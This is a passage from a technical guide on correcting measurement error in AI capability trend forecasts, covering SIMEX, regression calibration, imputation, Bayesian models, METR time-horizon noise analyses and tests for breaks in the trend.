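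This check is weak when compute errors are large. In the invented example, a fit that leaves out the real scatter has an MSWD of only about 1.2, even though that scatter is larger than the score error. With 50 models, chance moves the MSWD up or down by about 0.2, so a forecaster could easily conclude that there was no real scatter. The forecaster would need about 200 models for the excess over 1 to be twice its chance variation.

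One common approach is to increase the real scatter in the formula until the MSWD equals 1. With equal error sizes and unlimited data, this gives the same line as the moment correction. But when Kelly simulated 270,000 datasets of 25, 50 or 100 points, with errors that differed by point, the approach tended to overestimate the slope. Alternately estimating the scatter and the slope until both settled reduced the bias but made the estimates considerably more variable. When the measurement errors were large, the approach often estimated the real scatter as zero.

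Minimising the sum over both the slope and the scatter fails, because the sum always falls as the assumed scatter rises, so the fitted scatter would grow towards infinity. Kelly also considers maximising the full likelihood that corresponds to this formula, which implicitly assumes that true compute is equally likely to take any value. If the error sizes are the same for every point, this method gives the ordinary least-squares line, with its full attenuation.

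Weighting by precision can also bias the line if the size of a model's error depends on its measured value, according to *Linear Regression for Astronomical Data with Measurement Errors and Intrinsic Scatter*. If the most capable models have the least certain compute, York's method will give them little weight and fit the trend mainly to smaller, better-documented models. The covariance in the formula applies only to the two errors of a single model, so an error shared by several models needs a full covariance matrix, as in generalised least squares.

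Outliers can distort these methods too. A distilled model would be an outlier if its compute figure omitted its teacher's compute. *Robust Line Estimation With Errors in Both Variables* tested orthogonal regression on data rescaled by the size of the errors, which is the general form of Deming regression. In simulations, it was suitable only for large samples without outliers. The paper proposes a modified method that resists outliers even in small samples, but it needs a good preliminary estimate of the slope.

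### When the assumed error size is wrong

The accuracy of the moment correction depends on the error variance the forecaster supplies. The table uses the same recorded data from the invented example throughout and varies only the assumed compute error. The real scatter is the value the correction implies for each assumed error.

| Assumed compute error (standard deviation) | Corrected slope | Implied real scatter | Crossing point |
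|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.8 | 5.6 points | 10^28.2 FLOP |
| 0.50 | 8.9 | 4.5 points | 10^27.8 FLOP |
| 0.61 (true) | 10.0 | 3.0 points | 10^27.5 FLOP |
| 0.66 | 10.7 | 1.5 points | 10^27.3 FLOP |
| 0.80 | 13.7 | impossible | 10^26.8 FLOP |

In the last row, the variance of the real scatter would have to be negative, and the slope is above the limit of 11.3. Unless this is a chance result from a small sample, the forecaster must have assumed too much compute error or made another mistake, such as treating Berkson error as classical. The check can rule out only assumed errors that are too large. If the assumed error is too small, the answer still looks plausible, because the missing compute error is counted as real scatter.

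The slope rises faster and faster as the assumed error variance approaches the recorded variance of 1.37, but the crossing point moves steadily. Its distance from the average model is

25 points × (var(w) − assumed error variance) / cov(w, v),

so each additional 0.1 of assumed variance brings the crossing closer by 0.25 orders of magnitude, or about four to five months of compute growth. Forecasters can use this to test how much the error size matters before deciding whether to spend more effort on estimating it.

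### Small samples

Correcting the slope makes it less biased but also less precise. For 20 models from the invented example, the BCES variance formula gives the corrected slope a standard error of about 2.0 points per order of magnitude, compared with 1.2 for the uncorrected slope. The correction is still worthwhile here because the uncorrected slope is also 2.7 points too low on average, which brings its typical total error to about 3.0.

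The correction is less reliable in a sample of frontier models. If true compute has a standard deviation of only 0.5 orders of magnitude, the variance of recorded compute is 0.62, of which 0.37 is error. With 20 models, the standard error of the corrected slope is about 6, which makes a slope of 10 almost uninformative. The recorded variance also differs from sample to sample, and in about 9% of samples it would fall below 0.37 by chance. The correction would then produce a negative denominator, and usually a negative slope, even though the forecaster had assumed exactly the right error size. Samples in which the denominator is just above zero are more dangerous, because they give very large positive slopes that a forecaster might mistake for rapid progress.

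In Kelly's simulations, the moment correction was also approximately unbiased when the error was no larger than the true spread of the input, and it became unstable as the error variance approached the recorded variance. Kelly still preferred it to adjusting the scatter until the fit looks right, if the input errors are not too large.

### Choosing a method

For most capability datasets, the moment correction is the best starting point because it requires an estimate of the compute error but no prior estimate of real scatter. It is suitable when the classical error variance is less than about half the recorded variance of compute (λ above 0.5). The forecaster should calculate the slope at the smallest and largest plausible error sizes, and discard any value that implies real scatter further below zero than chance could explain.

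York's method is worth using when the compute errors differ greatly between models and their size is unrelated to compute or capability. The forecaster must add the real scatter to the vertical variance, and can take its value from the moment correction. Deming regression, with the same addition, is enough if all the models have similar errors. Orthogonal regression in raw units and geometric mean regression are poor choices for a threshold forecast because neither uses what the forecaster knows about the errors.

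If λ is below about 0.5, or the sample has only about a dozen models, no single corrected slope is very reliable. The forecaster can widen the range of compute by adding older or smaller models, if they follow the same trend, or get better compute figures for the models already in the sample. Otherwise, the forecaster should report the crossing points at the two limits of the slope, or use simulation or a Bayesian model, which can include uncertainty about the error sizes in the result.

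## Simulation, calibration and Bayesian corrections

The moment correction fits a straight line and uses only the average error variance, so it can't handle a curved trend or account for some models' figures being more uncertain than others. Epidemiologists have the same difficulties with diet and pollution data and use more flexible methods. These methods still need an outside estimate of the size of the errors, but a rough one is enough to start. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, an analyst without better data can take an error variance from the literature or from experts.

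### SIMEX

SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, shows how noise affects a fit by adding more of it. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* describes a simulation step followed by an extrapolation step. For a capability trend, the procedure is:

1. Add random noise to every recorded compute figure. The variance of this noise is ζ times the known error variance, with ζ at 0.5, for example. Refit the trend, repeat this many times, and average the results.
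2. Do the same for larger values of ζ, such as 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. Fit a curve to these averages and to the original result at ζ = 0, then extend it back to ζ = −1.

The recorded figures already contain the original error, so the total error variance is (1 + ζ) × var(u), which is zero when ζ is −1. A simulation can't add noise with negative variance, so the last step has to be an extrapolation to ζ = −1.

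In the invented example, the fitted slope is 7.3 with no added noise, 5.7 when ζ is 1 and 4.7 when ζ is 2. The corrected slope depends on which curve the forecaster extends through such values:

| Curve used to extrapolate the slope | Corrected slope | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8.4 | 10^28.0 FLOP |
| Exponential | 9.1 | 10^27.7 FLOP |
| Quadratic | 9.4 | 10^27.7 FLOP |
| Reciprocal, 1/(c + dζ) | 10.0 (true) | 10^27.5 FLOP |

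The reciprocal curve is exact here because the attenuation formula has the same shape. The other curves correct too little, especially when the errors are larger. In the sample of leading developers' models, where the reliability ratio is 0.40, the quadratic curve raises the slope from 4.0 to only 6.3.

A forecaster can reduce this problem by extrapolating the crossing point instead of the slope. In the invented example, the crossing point is 10^28.4 FLOP at ζ = 0, 10^29.4 at ζ = 1 and 10^30.3 at ζ = 2. Apart from rounding, the exponents lie on a straight line, and extending it back to ζ = −1 gives the correct 10^27.5. In small samples, the forecaster should use the median crossing point at each noise level, because a few noisy refits will have slopes close to zero, which put the crossing extremely far away.

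For a straight line, SIMEX has no advantage over the moment correction. It is more useful when no simple formula exists, because the forecaster only has to rerun the usual fitting program. The forecaster can also match the noise added for each AI model to that model's confidence class. *Regional Admixture Mapping and Structured Association Testing*, a genetics paper, notes that SIMEX takes more computing than regression calibration but works with many nonlinear models. *A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* extends the method to errors in both the input and the outcome.

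### METR's analysis of noisy task lengths

In March 2026, Alexander Barry used SIMEX to estimate how errors in task lengths affect METR's time horizons. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. If it has no such times, a researcher estimates the length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR relied on expert estimates for 29% of its tasks.

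Barry first measured the noise. Tasks that several people had completed showed how much individual times vary, and tasks with both an estimate and real times showed how far the estimates were off. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Barry therefore assumed these errors in the natural logarithm of task length:

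- For a task that n people completed, the standard deviation is 0.78/√n. With four people it is 0.39, or a factor of about 1.5.
- For a task with an estimated length, it is 1.05, or a factor of about 2.9.
- The shortest tasks have no error. METR timed them differently, and they hardly affect the results.

Barry created 200 datasets at each level of added noise and refitted the success curves. He then fitted an exponential curve to the change in the horizon and extended it back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

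Task length is the input of the success curve, so noise in it flattens the curve and moves the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. Opus 4.6's 50% point is near the long end of the suite, where the flattened curve drops to 50% at too long a task length. Its 80% point is at much shorter lengths, where the flattened curve drops below 80% at too short a length.

Barry repeated the correction with some of the alternative success curves METR had tried:

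| Success curve for Opus 4.6 | Corrected 50% horizon | Change | Corrected 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Logistic with one slope for all AI models | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

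Before the correction, the 50% horizons from these four curves ranged from about 8 to 12 hours. Afterwards they differ by only about an hour, so noise in the task lengths may explain much of the earlier disagreement. A fifth method, which assumes no fixed curve shape, failed because some of its noised curves never crossed 50%.

Barry warns readers not to rely too heavily on these numbers. When he added about as much noise as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. He computed only point estimates of the corrected horizons. Overall, he thinks noise inflates frontier models' 50% horizons and that correcting for it would lower them by about 30%, but he can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

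#### What the correction does to a forecast

A 36% cut leaves 64% of the horizon, which is a loss of log₂(1/0.64), or 0.64 doublings. If horizons double every four months, close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023, making up the loss takes about 2.6 months. Making up a 60% cut would take about 5.3 months.

These delays assume that every model's horizon shrinks by the same percentage, which lowers the trend line without changing its slope. But Barry found that the noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. If only recent horizons shrink, the trend also becomes less steep.

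Suppose that horizons rose from 11 minutes to 12 hours over two years, which is about six doublings at four months each. The threshold is 192 hours, a little over a month of full-time work, so it is four more doublings away and the trend reaches it in 16 months. If the last horizon needs a 36% cut and the first is correct, there were only 5.36 doublings, so the doubling time is 4.5 months and the threshold is 4.64 doublings away. The trend then takes 20.8 months to reach it. That is a delay of almost five months, compared with 2.6 months if the doubling time had stayed at four months. The delay would be smaller if the forecaster fitted a line through many models and only the last few horizons changed.

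### When a recorded length is a best guess

Barry's correction treats the errors as classical, meaning that recorded task lengths scatter around the true ones. This is reasonable for timed tasks. But a researcher who estimates a length may choose a typical value for that kind of task, which makes the error at least partly Berkson.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's success curves alone can't show whether an AI system's risk of failure per minute of human work rises or falls as a task goes on. Earlier analysts had concluded from the shape of these curves that the risk falls. But tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

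Repeated runs can show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice on a 10-minute task is as hard as succeeding once on a 20-minute task of the same kind, so the curve for two successes is the curve for one success shifted by one doubling of task length. The shift is smaller than one doubling if the risk rises during a task, and larger if it falls. This inference assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

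Classical error in the human times exaggerates the shift because it spreads the recorded lengths more widely than the true ones. Zhao shows that the recorded shift is the true shift divided by the reliability ratio. With a ratio of 0.73, a true shift of 0.5 doublings would appear as 0.69. Berkson error leaves the shift unchanged because it blurs both curves in the same way.

SIMEX cannot be used to distinguish classical from Berkson error, because adding noise increases the shift in both cases. If the error is Berkson, extrapolating back to zero noise adds an unnecessary correction. In an artificial example, Zhao found that this correction was too large by 5.5% with error about the size METR assumed for one person's time, and by 9.9% with error about the size it assumed for an estimate.

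Zhao also ran SIMEX on METR's data with Barry's noise figures. The median shift for frontier models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 on the newer task suite. Both values are below one, which suggests a rising risk, but the result depends on where the human times came from. The 95% interval was entirely below one for nine of the ten frontier models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

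Berkson error also affects time horizons. Averaging an S-shaped curve over a range of true task lengths makes it shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon. If the errors are symmetric on the log scale, the 50% point does not change. Barry's 36% cut may therefore be too large if much of the error in the estimated lengths is Berkson. A forecaster could rerun SIMEX with noise added only to the timed tasks and compare the two results.

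### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each recorded input with the expected true value given that record, then fits the trend to the replaced values. If the error is classical and compute is normally distributed, the replacement is λ times the recorded log compute plus (1 − λ) times the average. The same adjustment turns an analyst's raw estimate into a best guess with Berkson error. The forecaster uses a separate λ for each confidence class. In the invented example, a recorded 10^27 FLOP becomes 10^26.8 if the figure is Confident, 10^26.5 if it is Likely and 10^26.1 if it is Speculative. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* describes calibration as suitable for unequal errors if taking logarithms makes their variance constant. For compute, taking logarithms makes the variance constant within a class, and the separate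 λ accounts for the differences between classes.

For a straight line with equal errors, calibration gives the same slope as the moment correction. The two differ when the trend bends. Suppose capability in the invented example levels off slightly, so that the true curve is

140 + 10(x − 25) − 0.5(x − 25)².

The true curve reaches the 165-point threshold at 10^27.9 FLOP. Fitting the curve to recorded compute multiplies the slope term by λ and the squared term by λ², which leaves the squared term at about half its true size. The fitted curve therefore levels off much less than the true one, and it reaches the threshold at 10^29.0 FLOP. A forecaster who corrected only the slope would get 10^27.7 FLOP, which is too early. Calibration restores both terms and leaves the curve about 0.1 points too low, which moves the crossing by 0.02 orders of magnitude. For an S-shaped curve, calibration is only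 approximate and becomes less accurate as the errors grow.

The average in the formula should be taken over comparable models. Suppose that the true compute of models released this year averages 10^26 FLOP, while the average for the whole dataset is 10^25. A recorded figure of 10^26 is then typical for its year and needs no adjustment, but calibration towards the overall average would cut it by about half, to 10^25.7. Chen and colleagues' warning about best guesses also applies here. Calibrated values can still give the wrong slope if error size is related to capability among models with equal true compute.

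Calibration also makes error bars too short if the forecaster treats the replaced values as exact. *Using random-forest multiple imputation to address bias of self-reported anthropometric measures* compares corrections for self-reported data in a Belgian health survey and makes this criticism of methods that rely on single predicted values. The forecaster can avoid the problem by resampling the models many times and recalculating the average, λ and the trend each time. If the error variance is uncertain, it should vary between repetitions too.

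### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation draws several plausible true values for each model instead of one expected value. The forecaster fits the trend to each completed dataset and averages the slopes. With L datasets, Rubin's rules give the variance of the averaged slope as

total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/L) × variance between the fitted slopes.

Suppose the slope's sampling variance averages 0.6 across 20 completed datasets, and the slope estimates vary between datasets with a variance of 0.8. The total variance is 0.6 + (1 + 1/20) × 0.8 = 1.44, so the standard error is 1.2. An analyst who used only one completed dataset would report a standard error of about 0.8.

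The draws must take account of the benchmark score. Suppose two models in the invented example both have a recorded compute of 10^27 FLOP, but one scores 150 points and the other 170. The lower-scoring model's recorded compute is more likely to be an overestimate. Given both score and recorded compute, the expected true compute is about 10^26.1 FLOP for the lower-scoring model and 10^27.5 for the other. Given recorded compute alone, it is 10^26.5 for both.

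If the draws ignore the scores, they add random variation to compute that is unrelated to capability. The completed compute values then have the correct variance of 1, but their covariance with the scores is 7.3 instead of 10. The fitted slope is therefore also 7.3, the same as with no correction. If the draws scatter around the recorded values without first moving towards the average, the compute values contain both the original measurement error and the error added by the draws, and the slope falls to 5.7.

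Using the scores need not contradict Epoch AI's advice to exclude compute figures imputed from benchmarks, because the danger lies in treating those figures as measurements. Proper imputation keeps the uncertainty in each draw and estimates the relation between compute and scores from models with independent evidence about their compute. A model without such evidence adds almost nothing to the estimate of the slope.

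This evidence could come from models whose developers disclosed their compute after outsiders had estimated it. The forecaster would predict the disclosed figure from the earlier estimate and the score, then use that relation to draw compute values for the other models. The Belgian comparison favored multiple imputation over calibration, but noted that multiple imputation needs a validation study of this kind. Compute disclosures are a poor substitute for such a study if developers who disclose their compute differ from those who don't.

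### Three corrections to one price regression

In the study of AI prices, Zhu regressed log price on capability and month, and compared calibration, imputation and no correction. Capability was therefore the input measured with error, as compute is in a threshold forecast.

Average posted prices rose by 0.07 log points a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but the models on sale became much more capable. The estimated fall in price at constant capability depends on how much the price rises with each unit of capability, and measurement error distorts that slope.

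| Treatment of error in capability | Median price slope per standard deviation of capability | Yearly decline in log price (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple imputation | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) |
| No correction | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) |

In ordinary terms, prices at constant capability fell by about 40%, 53% or 59% a year.

Zhu chose imputation in advance, with 20 draws for each model, but generated the draws from benchmark scores without using prices, the outcome. Zhu acknowledges that this omission biases the slope towards zero. The imputed slope is even flatter than the uncorrected one, which would make sense if the draws were scattered around the original estimates and so added further error.

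The calibrated slope is more surprising because it is flatter than the uncorrected one. With independent errors of equal size, calibration would have made it steeper. But the standard errors ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 on Zhu's scale, and calibration moves the least certain models furthest. If those models also had unusual prices for their capability, moving them could flatten the line. The decline also depended on the choice of average. It was 0.75 when each model was calibrated towards the average for the month in which it first had a price, and 0.63 when all models were calibrated towards one average.

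Zhu does not claim to know which of the three treatments is right. They nearly agree, at 0.34, 0.35 and 0.38, when Zhu leaves out the six anchor benchmarks that the audit flagged. The effect of the correction can therefore depend on how the analyst built the capability scale. In threshold forecasting, reasonable corrections are likely to disagree when the errors are very unequal.

### A Bayesian model of the whole problem

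A Bayesian model estimates the true compute, the true capability and the trend together. The forecaster starts with a prior, or range of plausible values, for each unknown.

For the invented example, the four lines of the basic setup become the following, where "~" means "is drawn from" and the second number in brackets is a standard deviation:

- True compute: x ~ Normal(m, t)
- Recorded compute: w ~ Normal(x, g × c)
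- True capability: y ~ Normal(a + b(x − 25), r)
- Recorded score: v ~ Normal(y, s)

Here c is the standard deviation for the model's confidence class (0.30, 0.61 or 0.91). The multiplier g allows all the classes to be too narrow or too wide by the same factor. The standard deviation of the real scatter is r, and that of the score error is s. Reasonable priors might be:

| Unknown | Prior | Reason |
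|---|---|---|
| Height of the trend at 10^25 FLOP, a | Normal(140, 20) | Wide enough for the data to decide |
| Slope, b | Normal(10, 10), positive values only | More compute should not reduce capability |
| Average true compute, m | Normal(25, 1) | The dataset's average is roughly known |
| Spread of true compute, t | Positive half of Normal(0, 1.5) | Allows narrow and wide samples |
| Error multiplier, g | Median 1, with 90% between 0.7 and 1.4 | The confidence classes may be wrong |
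| Real scatter, r | Positive half of Normal(0, 5) | Allows anything from almost none to about 10 points |
| Score error, s | Median 2, with 90% between 1.4 and 2.8 | The evaluators' error bars are only approximate |

Fitting the model produces several thousand draws. For each draw, the forecaster calculates the log compute at the crossing point as 25 + (165 − a)/b. The spread of the results gives an error bar that includes uncertainty about the size of the measurement errors.

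The priors for the error sizes still matter however many models the forecaster collects. In the invented example, unlimited data would rule out values of g above about 1.1, which would require negative real scatter, but would not distinguish between lower values. A g of 0.7 puts the crossing at 10^28.0 FLOP, and a g of 1.1 puts it at 10^27.3, about five times lower. A narrower prior for g would make the forecast more precise, but the extra precision would come from the forecaster's opinion. *Bayesian adjustment for measurement error in continuous exposures*, which combines a classical error model with a model of the true exposures in the same way, therefore reports results for several assumed error sizes.

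The line for true compute is also essential, because treating every value of x as equally likely would bring the attenuation back.

With this approach, the forecaster can change one assumption without rebuilding the rest. For Berkson error, the first two lines become x ~ Normal(w, g × c). For a closed model with no compute estimate, the forecaster leaves out the second line, so the score and the other models determine the likely range of x. If undisclosed training runs are probably larger, those models can have their own average. Errors shared by several models need an extra term in each model's equation.

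#### Adding the difficulty of each task

A similar model can treat the difficulty of each task as unknown. Nguyen and Fithian did this for 26 AI systems and METR's 228 tasks, although they fitted their model by maximum likelihood, without priors. In their model, a task's difficulty for AI is a smooth function of how long it takes humans, plus one deviation for its task family and another for the task itself. They also allowed repeated runs to be correlated. An AI system's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases; independent runs would have done so in about 60%.

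Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures, the model predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight-line version did. It changed the horizon estimates most for AI systems in the 2–15 minute range, sometimes moving them outside METR's 95% intervals. Those systems are among the earlier points in the trend, so a forecast could change even if the newest horizons stayed the same.

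Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR measured the human times well. In their model, difficulty varies around the recorded time, as in a Berkson model, so the fit doesn't correct for classical error in the times. A fuller version would also let the recorded time vary around an unknown true time, using Barry's noise figures as priors. Barry suggests Bayesian modelling of this noise as a possible next step.

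### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the forecaster must supply | Main assumptions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMEX | The error size and a program that can refit the trend | Classical error and a suitable extrapolation curve | Corrects too little when errors are large, or makes a needless correction for Berkson error |
| Regression calibration | The error size, and the average and spread of true compute | Classical error whose size is unrelated to capability at equal true compute | Shrinks towards the wrong average, or gives error bars that are too short |
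| Multiple imputation | A way to predict true compute from recorded compute and score, ideally from validation data | The same relation holds for models without validation data | Flattens the slope if the draws ignore the score |
| Bayesian model | Priors for the error sizes and a distribution for true compute | Every line of the model is roughly right | Presents the forecaster's prior as if it were a finding |

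The Bayesian paper cites an earlier comparison in which likelihood-based methods, including Bayesian ones, outperformed calibration and SIMEX under several kinds of error. That is a good reason to prefer likelihood-based methods when the forecaster can describe the errors with some confidence. Researchers are still working out how to compare the methods fairly for flexible curves, and *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) sets out a blinded simulation study to do this.

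With a few dozen models and a gently curved trend, regression calibration is a good first choice because it is quick and easy to check. SIMEX suits time horizons better because each refit can repeat the whole calculation, from task lengths to trend. The Bayesian model is worth the extra work when the sample is small, the error sizes are uncertain or many compute figures are missing. Multiple imputation is hard to justify until more developers disclose the compute used for models whose compute outsiders have already estimated.

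A forecaster who runs two of these methods should assume the same error size in both. If the crossing points still differ, the likely causes are the extrapolation curve, the average used for calibration, or a few models with very uncertain compute. Refitting without those models will show whether they cause the difference.

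## When the trend itself changes

The corrections for measurement error assume that a single trend covers the whole period. If progress sped up or slowed down partway through, a line fitted to all the data will give a wrong forecast of the threshold, however well the forecaster has corrected for measurement error. Errors in compute can also make a steady trend look as if it changed. If the forecaster responds to a change by dropping the older models, errors in compute will distort the new fit more than they distorted the old one.

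### Four kinds of change

In the notation of the basic model, true capability is y = a + bx + q, where x is the logarithm of training compute. The trend can change in at least four ways:

| Kind of change | What happens to the equation |
|---|---|
| Break in slope | b takes a new value after some date |
| Gradual curvature | The line becomes a curve, for example through an extra x² term |
| Algorithmic progress | a rises with date, so the same compute yields more capability |
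| Change in what compute buys | Training compute no longer covers the main inputs, so a and b can both shift |

As long as b is constant, the capability of typical new models rises each year by

yearly gain = b × (yearly growth in log compute) + (yearly rise in a).

A speed-up on a chart of capability against date could come from a higher b, a faster rise in a, or faster growth in compute. In the last case, the line of capability against compute has not changed. The forecaster should plot capability against both date and compute before deciding that the trend has broken.

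Ho and colleagues estimated the rise in a by taking b from single Llama families and attributing the rest of each frontier model's capability to its algorithms. They found that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, out of a total of 0.55, which means the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Both estimates are very uncertain. Algorithms might add anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and compute requirements might not have fallen or might have fallen as much as fiftyfold a year. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally. If they help large runs more, b rises along with a, but Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this.

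The fourth kind of change appears in OpenAI's models. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Ho and colleagues place it 0.56 units higher in capability. A line through those two models alone would slope downwards. One likely reason is that GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Training compute doesn't include the computation used to produce each answer.

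*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how much a model's measured capability can change with its reasoning setting, even when training compute is identical. In its tests, an AI model proposes machine-learning experiments and a separate coding agent runs them. The compute multiplier is the computing time that the best human expert's experiments needed to reach a given score, divided by the time that the AI model's experiments needed. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, though the intervals around both values are wide.

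*Reinforcement learning*, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, may also have caused a temporary speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's newer estimates, predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of developers' compute. While the share is small, developers can expand this training much faster than their total compute. For example, raising the share from 1% to 50% multiplies the compute used for reinforcement learning by fifty, on top of any growth in the total, but a developer can do that only once.

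### Testing for a break

The Chow test compares one line through all the models with separate lines before and after a chosen date. Let S₁ be the sum of squared residuals around the single line, S₂ the total around the two separate lines, and n the number of models. The test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)].

Two lines always fit at least as well as one. F shows whether the improvement is large compared with the scatter that remains.

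With 17 models and a date chosen in advance, F exceeds 3.8 by chance about 5% of the time. But forecasters rarely know the date in advance. If they try every date and keep the largest F, it will exceed 3.8 by chance more often, so they need a higher cutoff.

Jaffe and Sherburn scanned for a break in this way using 17 frontier models, trying every release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest F was 26.5, at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. To judge this value, they generated 3,000 artificial series with no break by resampling the residuals of the single line, and scanned each one the same way. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F that large. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54 months) and every 3.0 months after it (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

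They ran the same scan on a second measure, the quality of each model's final result regardless of how much computing time it took. The largest F-statistic was 7.2, on the same date. The p-value would have been about 0.008 if they had chosen that date in advance, but it was 0.12 after allowing for the search over dates, so they kept a single trend for this measure.

The date of a break in the trend is an estimate. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break in the compute multiplier stayed at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws and mostly moved to a nearby release in the others. Holding the date fixed would have narrowed the interval for the later doubling time to 2.3–4.8 months. Forecasters who resample the data should therefore re-estimate the date in every draw.

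They also plotted the multiplier against Epoch AI's capability index instead of the date. If a general speed-up in AI had caused the break, the break should have disappeared in this plot. It remained at GPT-5.2, with the multiplier doubling every 15.7 index points before that model and every 4.6 points after it. Something about this kind of work, or about the way the multiplier measures it, changed relative to general capability.

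#### A possible break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues scored frontier models on their own scale and fitted a line with one breakpoint to the scores. The breakpoint fell in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The increase, a factor of 1.95, was just short of the factor of 2 they had set for reporting an acceleration. A threshold 1.65 units away would take 4.7 years to reach at the earlier pace and 2.4 years at the later one.

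The method was tested on artificial data, where the right answer was known. When all models began to improve twice as fast and the noise was moderate, it detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

False alarms are a bigger problem. In artificial data with no acceleration, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and that the method would certainly detect it. After an alarm, the chance rises only to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

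The estimated breakpoint came several months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models may still explain much of the change, since every model that advanced the frontier on this scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Noise in the series can easily make the estimated breakpoint several months too early.

### METR's doubling times

Time horizons give some support for a speed-up at around the same time. Kwa and colleagues noted in their original study that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. METR later calculated doubling times from three starting points on both of its task suites:

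| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Time for four doublings, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 26 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 17 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 12 months |

Four doublings take a 12-hour horizon to a little over a month of full-time work. The choice of starting point alone moves the forecast date for reaching that horizon by more than a year.

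These three rows are not independent evidence, because each window contains the next. Either a sudden break or a smooth curve that steepens throughout would produce this pattern. The shortest window contains the fewest models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. For models since 2023, the 95% intervals are 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one.

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. Moving to the new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so follow a slightly different trend. Doubling times also shorten on the old suite, so the new tasks don't explain all of the speed-up. METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the top row combines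 their old values with newer ones.

Data on models up to April 2026 show no sign of a return to the slower pace before 2023. Poleg, who tracks METR's results, reports a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, compared with about 188 days for the whole series.

### Letting the slope drift

A break test looks for one sudden change. If the pace of progress changes often and by small amounts, a state-space model is more suitable. It treats the current level of capability and the current pace as unobserved quantities that move over time:

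- Recorded score: v = level + score error
- Level one year later: level + pace
- Pace one year later: pace + z, where z has an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ

The usual way to estimate these quantities is with a Kalman filter. It predicts the next score from the current estimates of level and pace, then adjusts both estimates to bring the prediction closer to the recorded score. The adjustment is larger when the score is more precise. If τ is zero, the pace never changes and the result is a straight line. If τ is large, the estimates depend mostly on the latest few models' scores.

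A drifting pace makes distant forecasts much less certain. Over h years, the drift alone adds a standard deviation of roughly τ√(h³/3) to the predicted level. If τ is 2 points a year in the invented example, the drift adds 1.2 points of uncertainty one year ahead and 9.2 points four years ahead, which is eight times as much. If the pace were constant but imperfectly estimated, the uncertainty would only quadruple.

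Estimating τ from a short series is hard because the best-fitting value is often exactly zero even when the pace drifts. The forecast is then a straight line with error bars that are too short. A prior for τ avoids this. The change that Ho and colleagues found, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, gives a rough idea of how much the pace can vary.

The same method works with compute as an input. The forecaster can let the intercept *a* drift to represent algorithmic progress, keep the slope *b* constant, and include the Bayesian model's line for true compute to avoid attenuation.

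### Several shapes fit the same data

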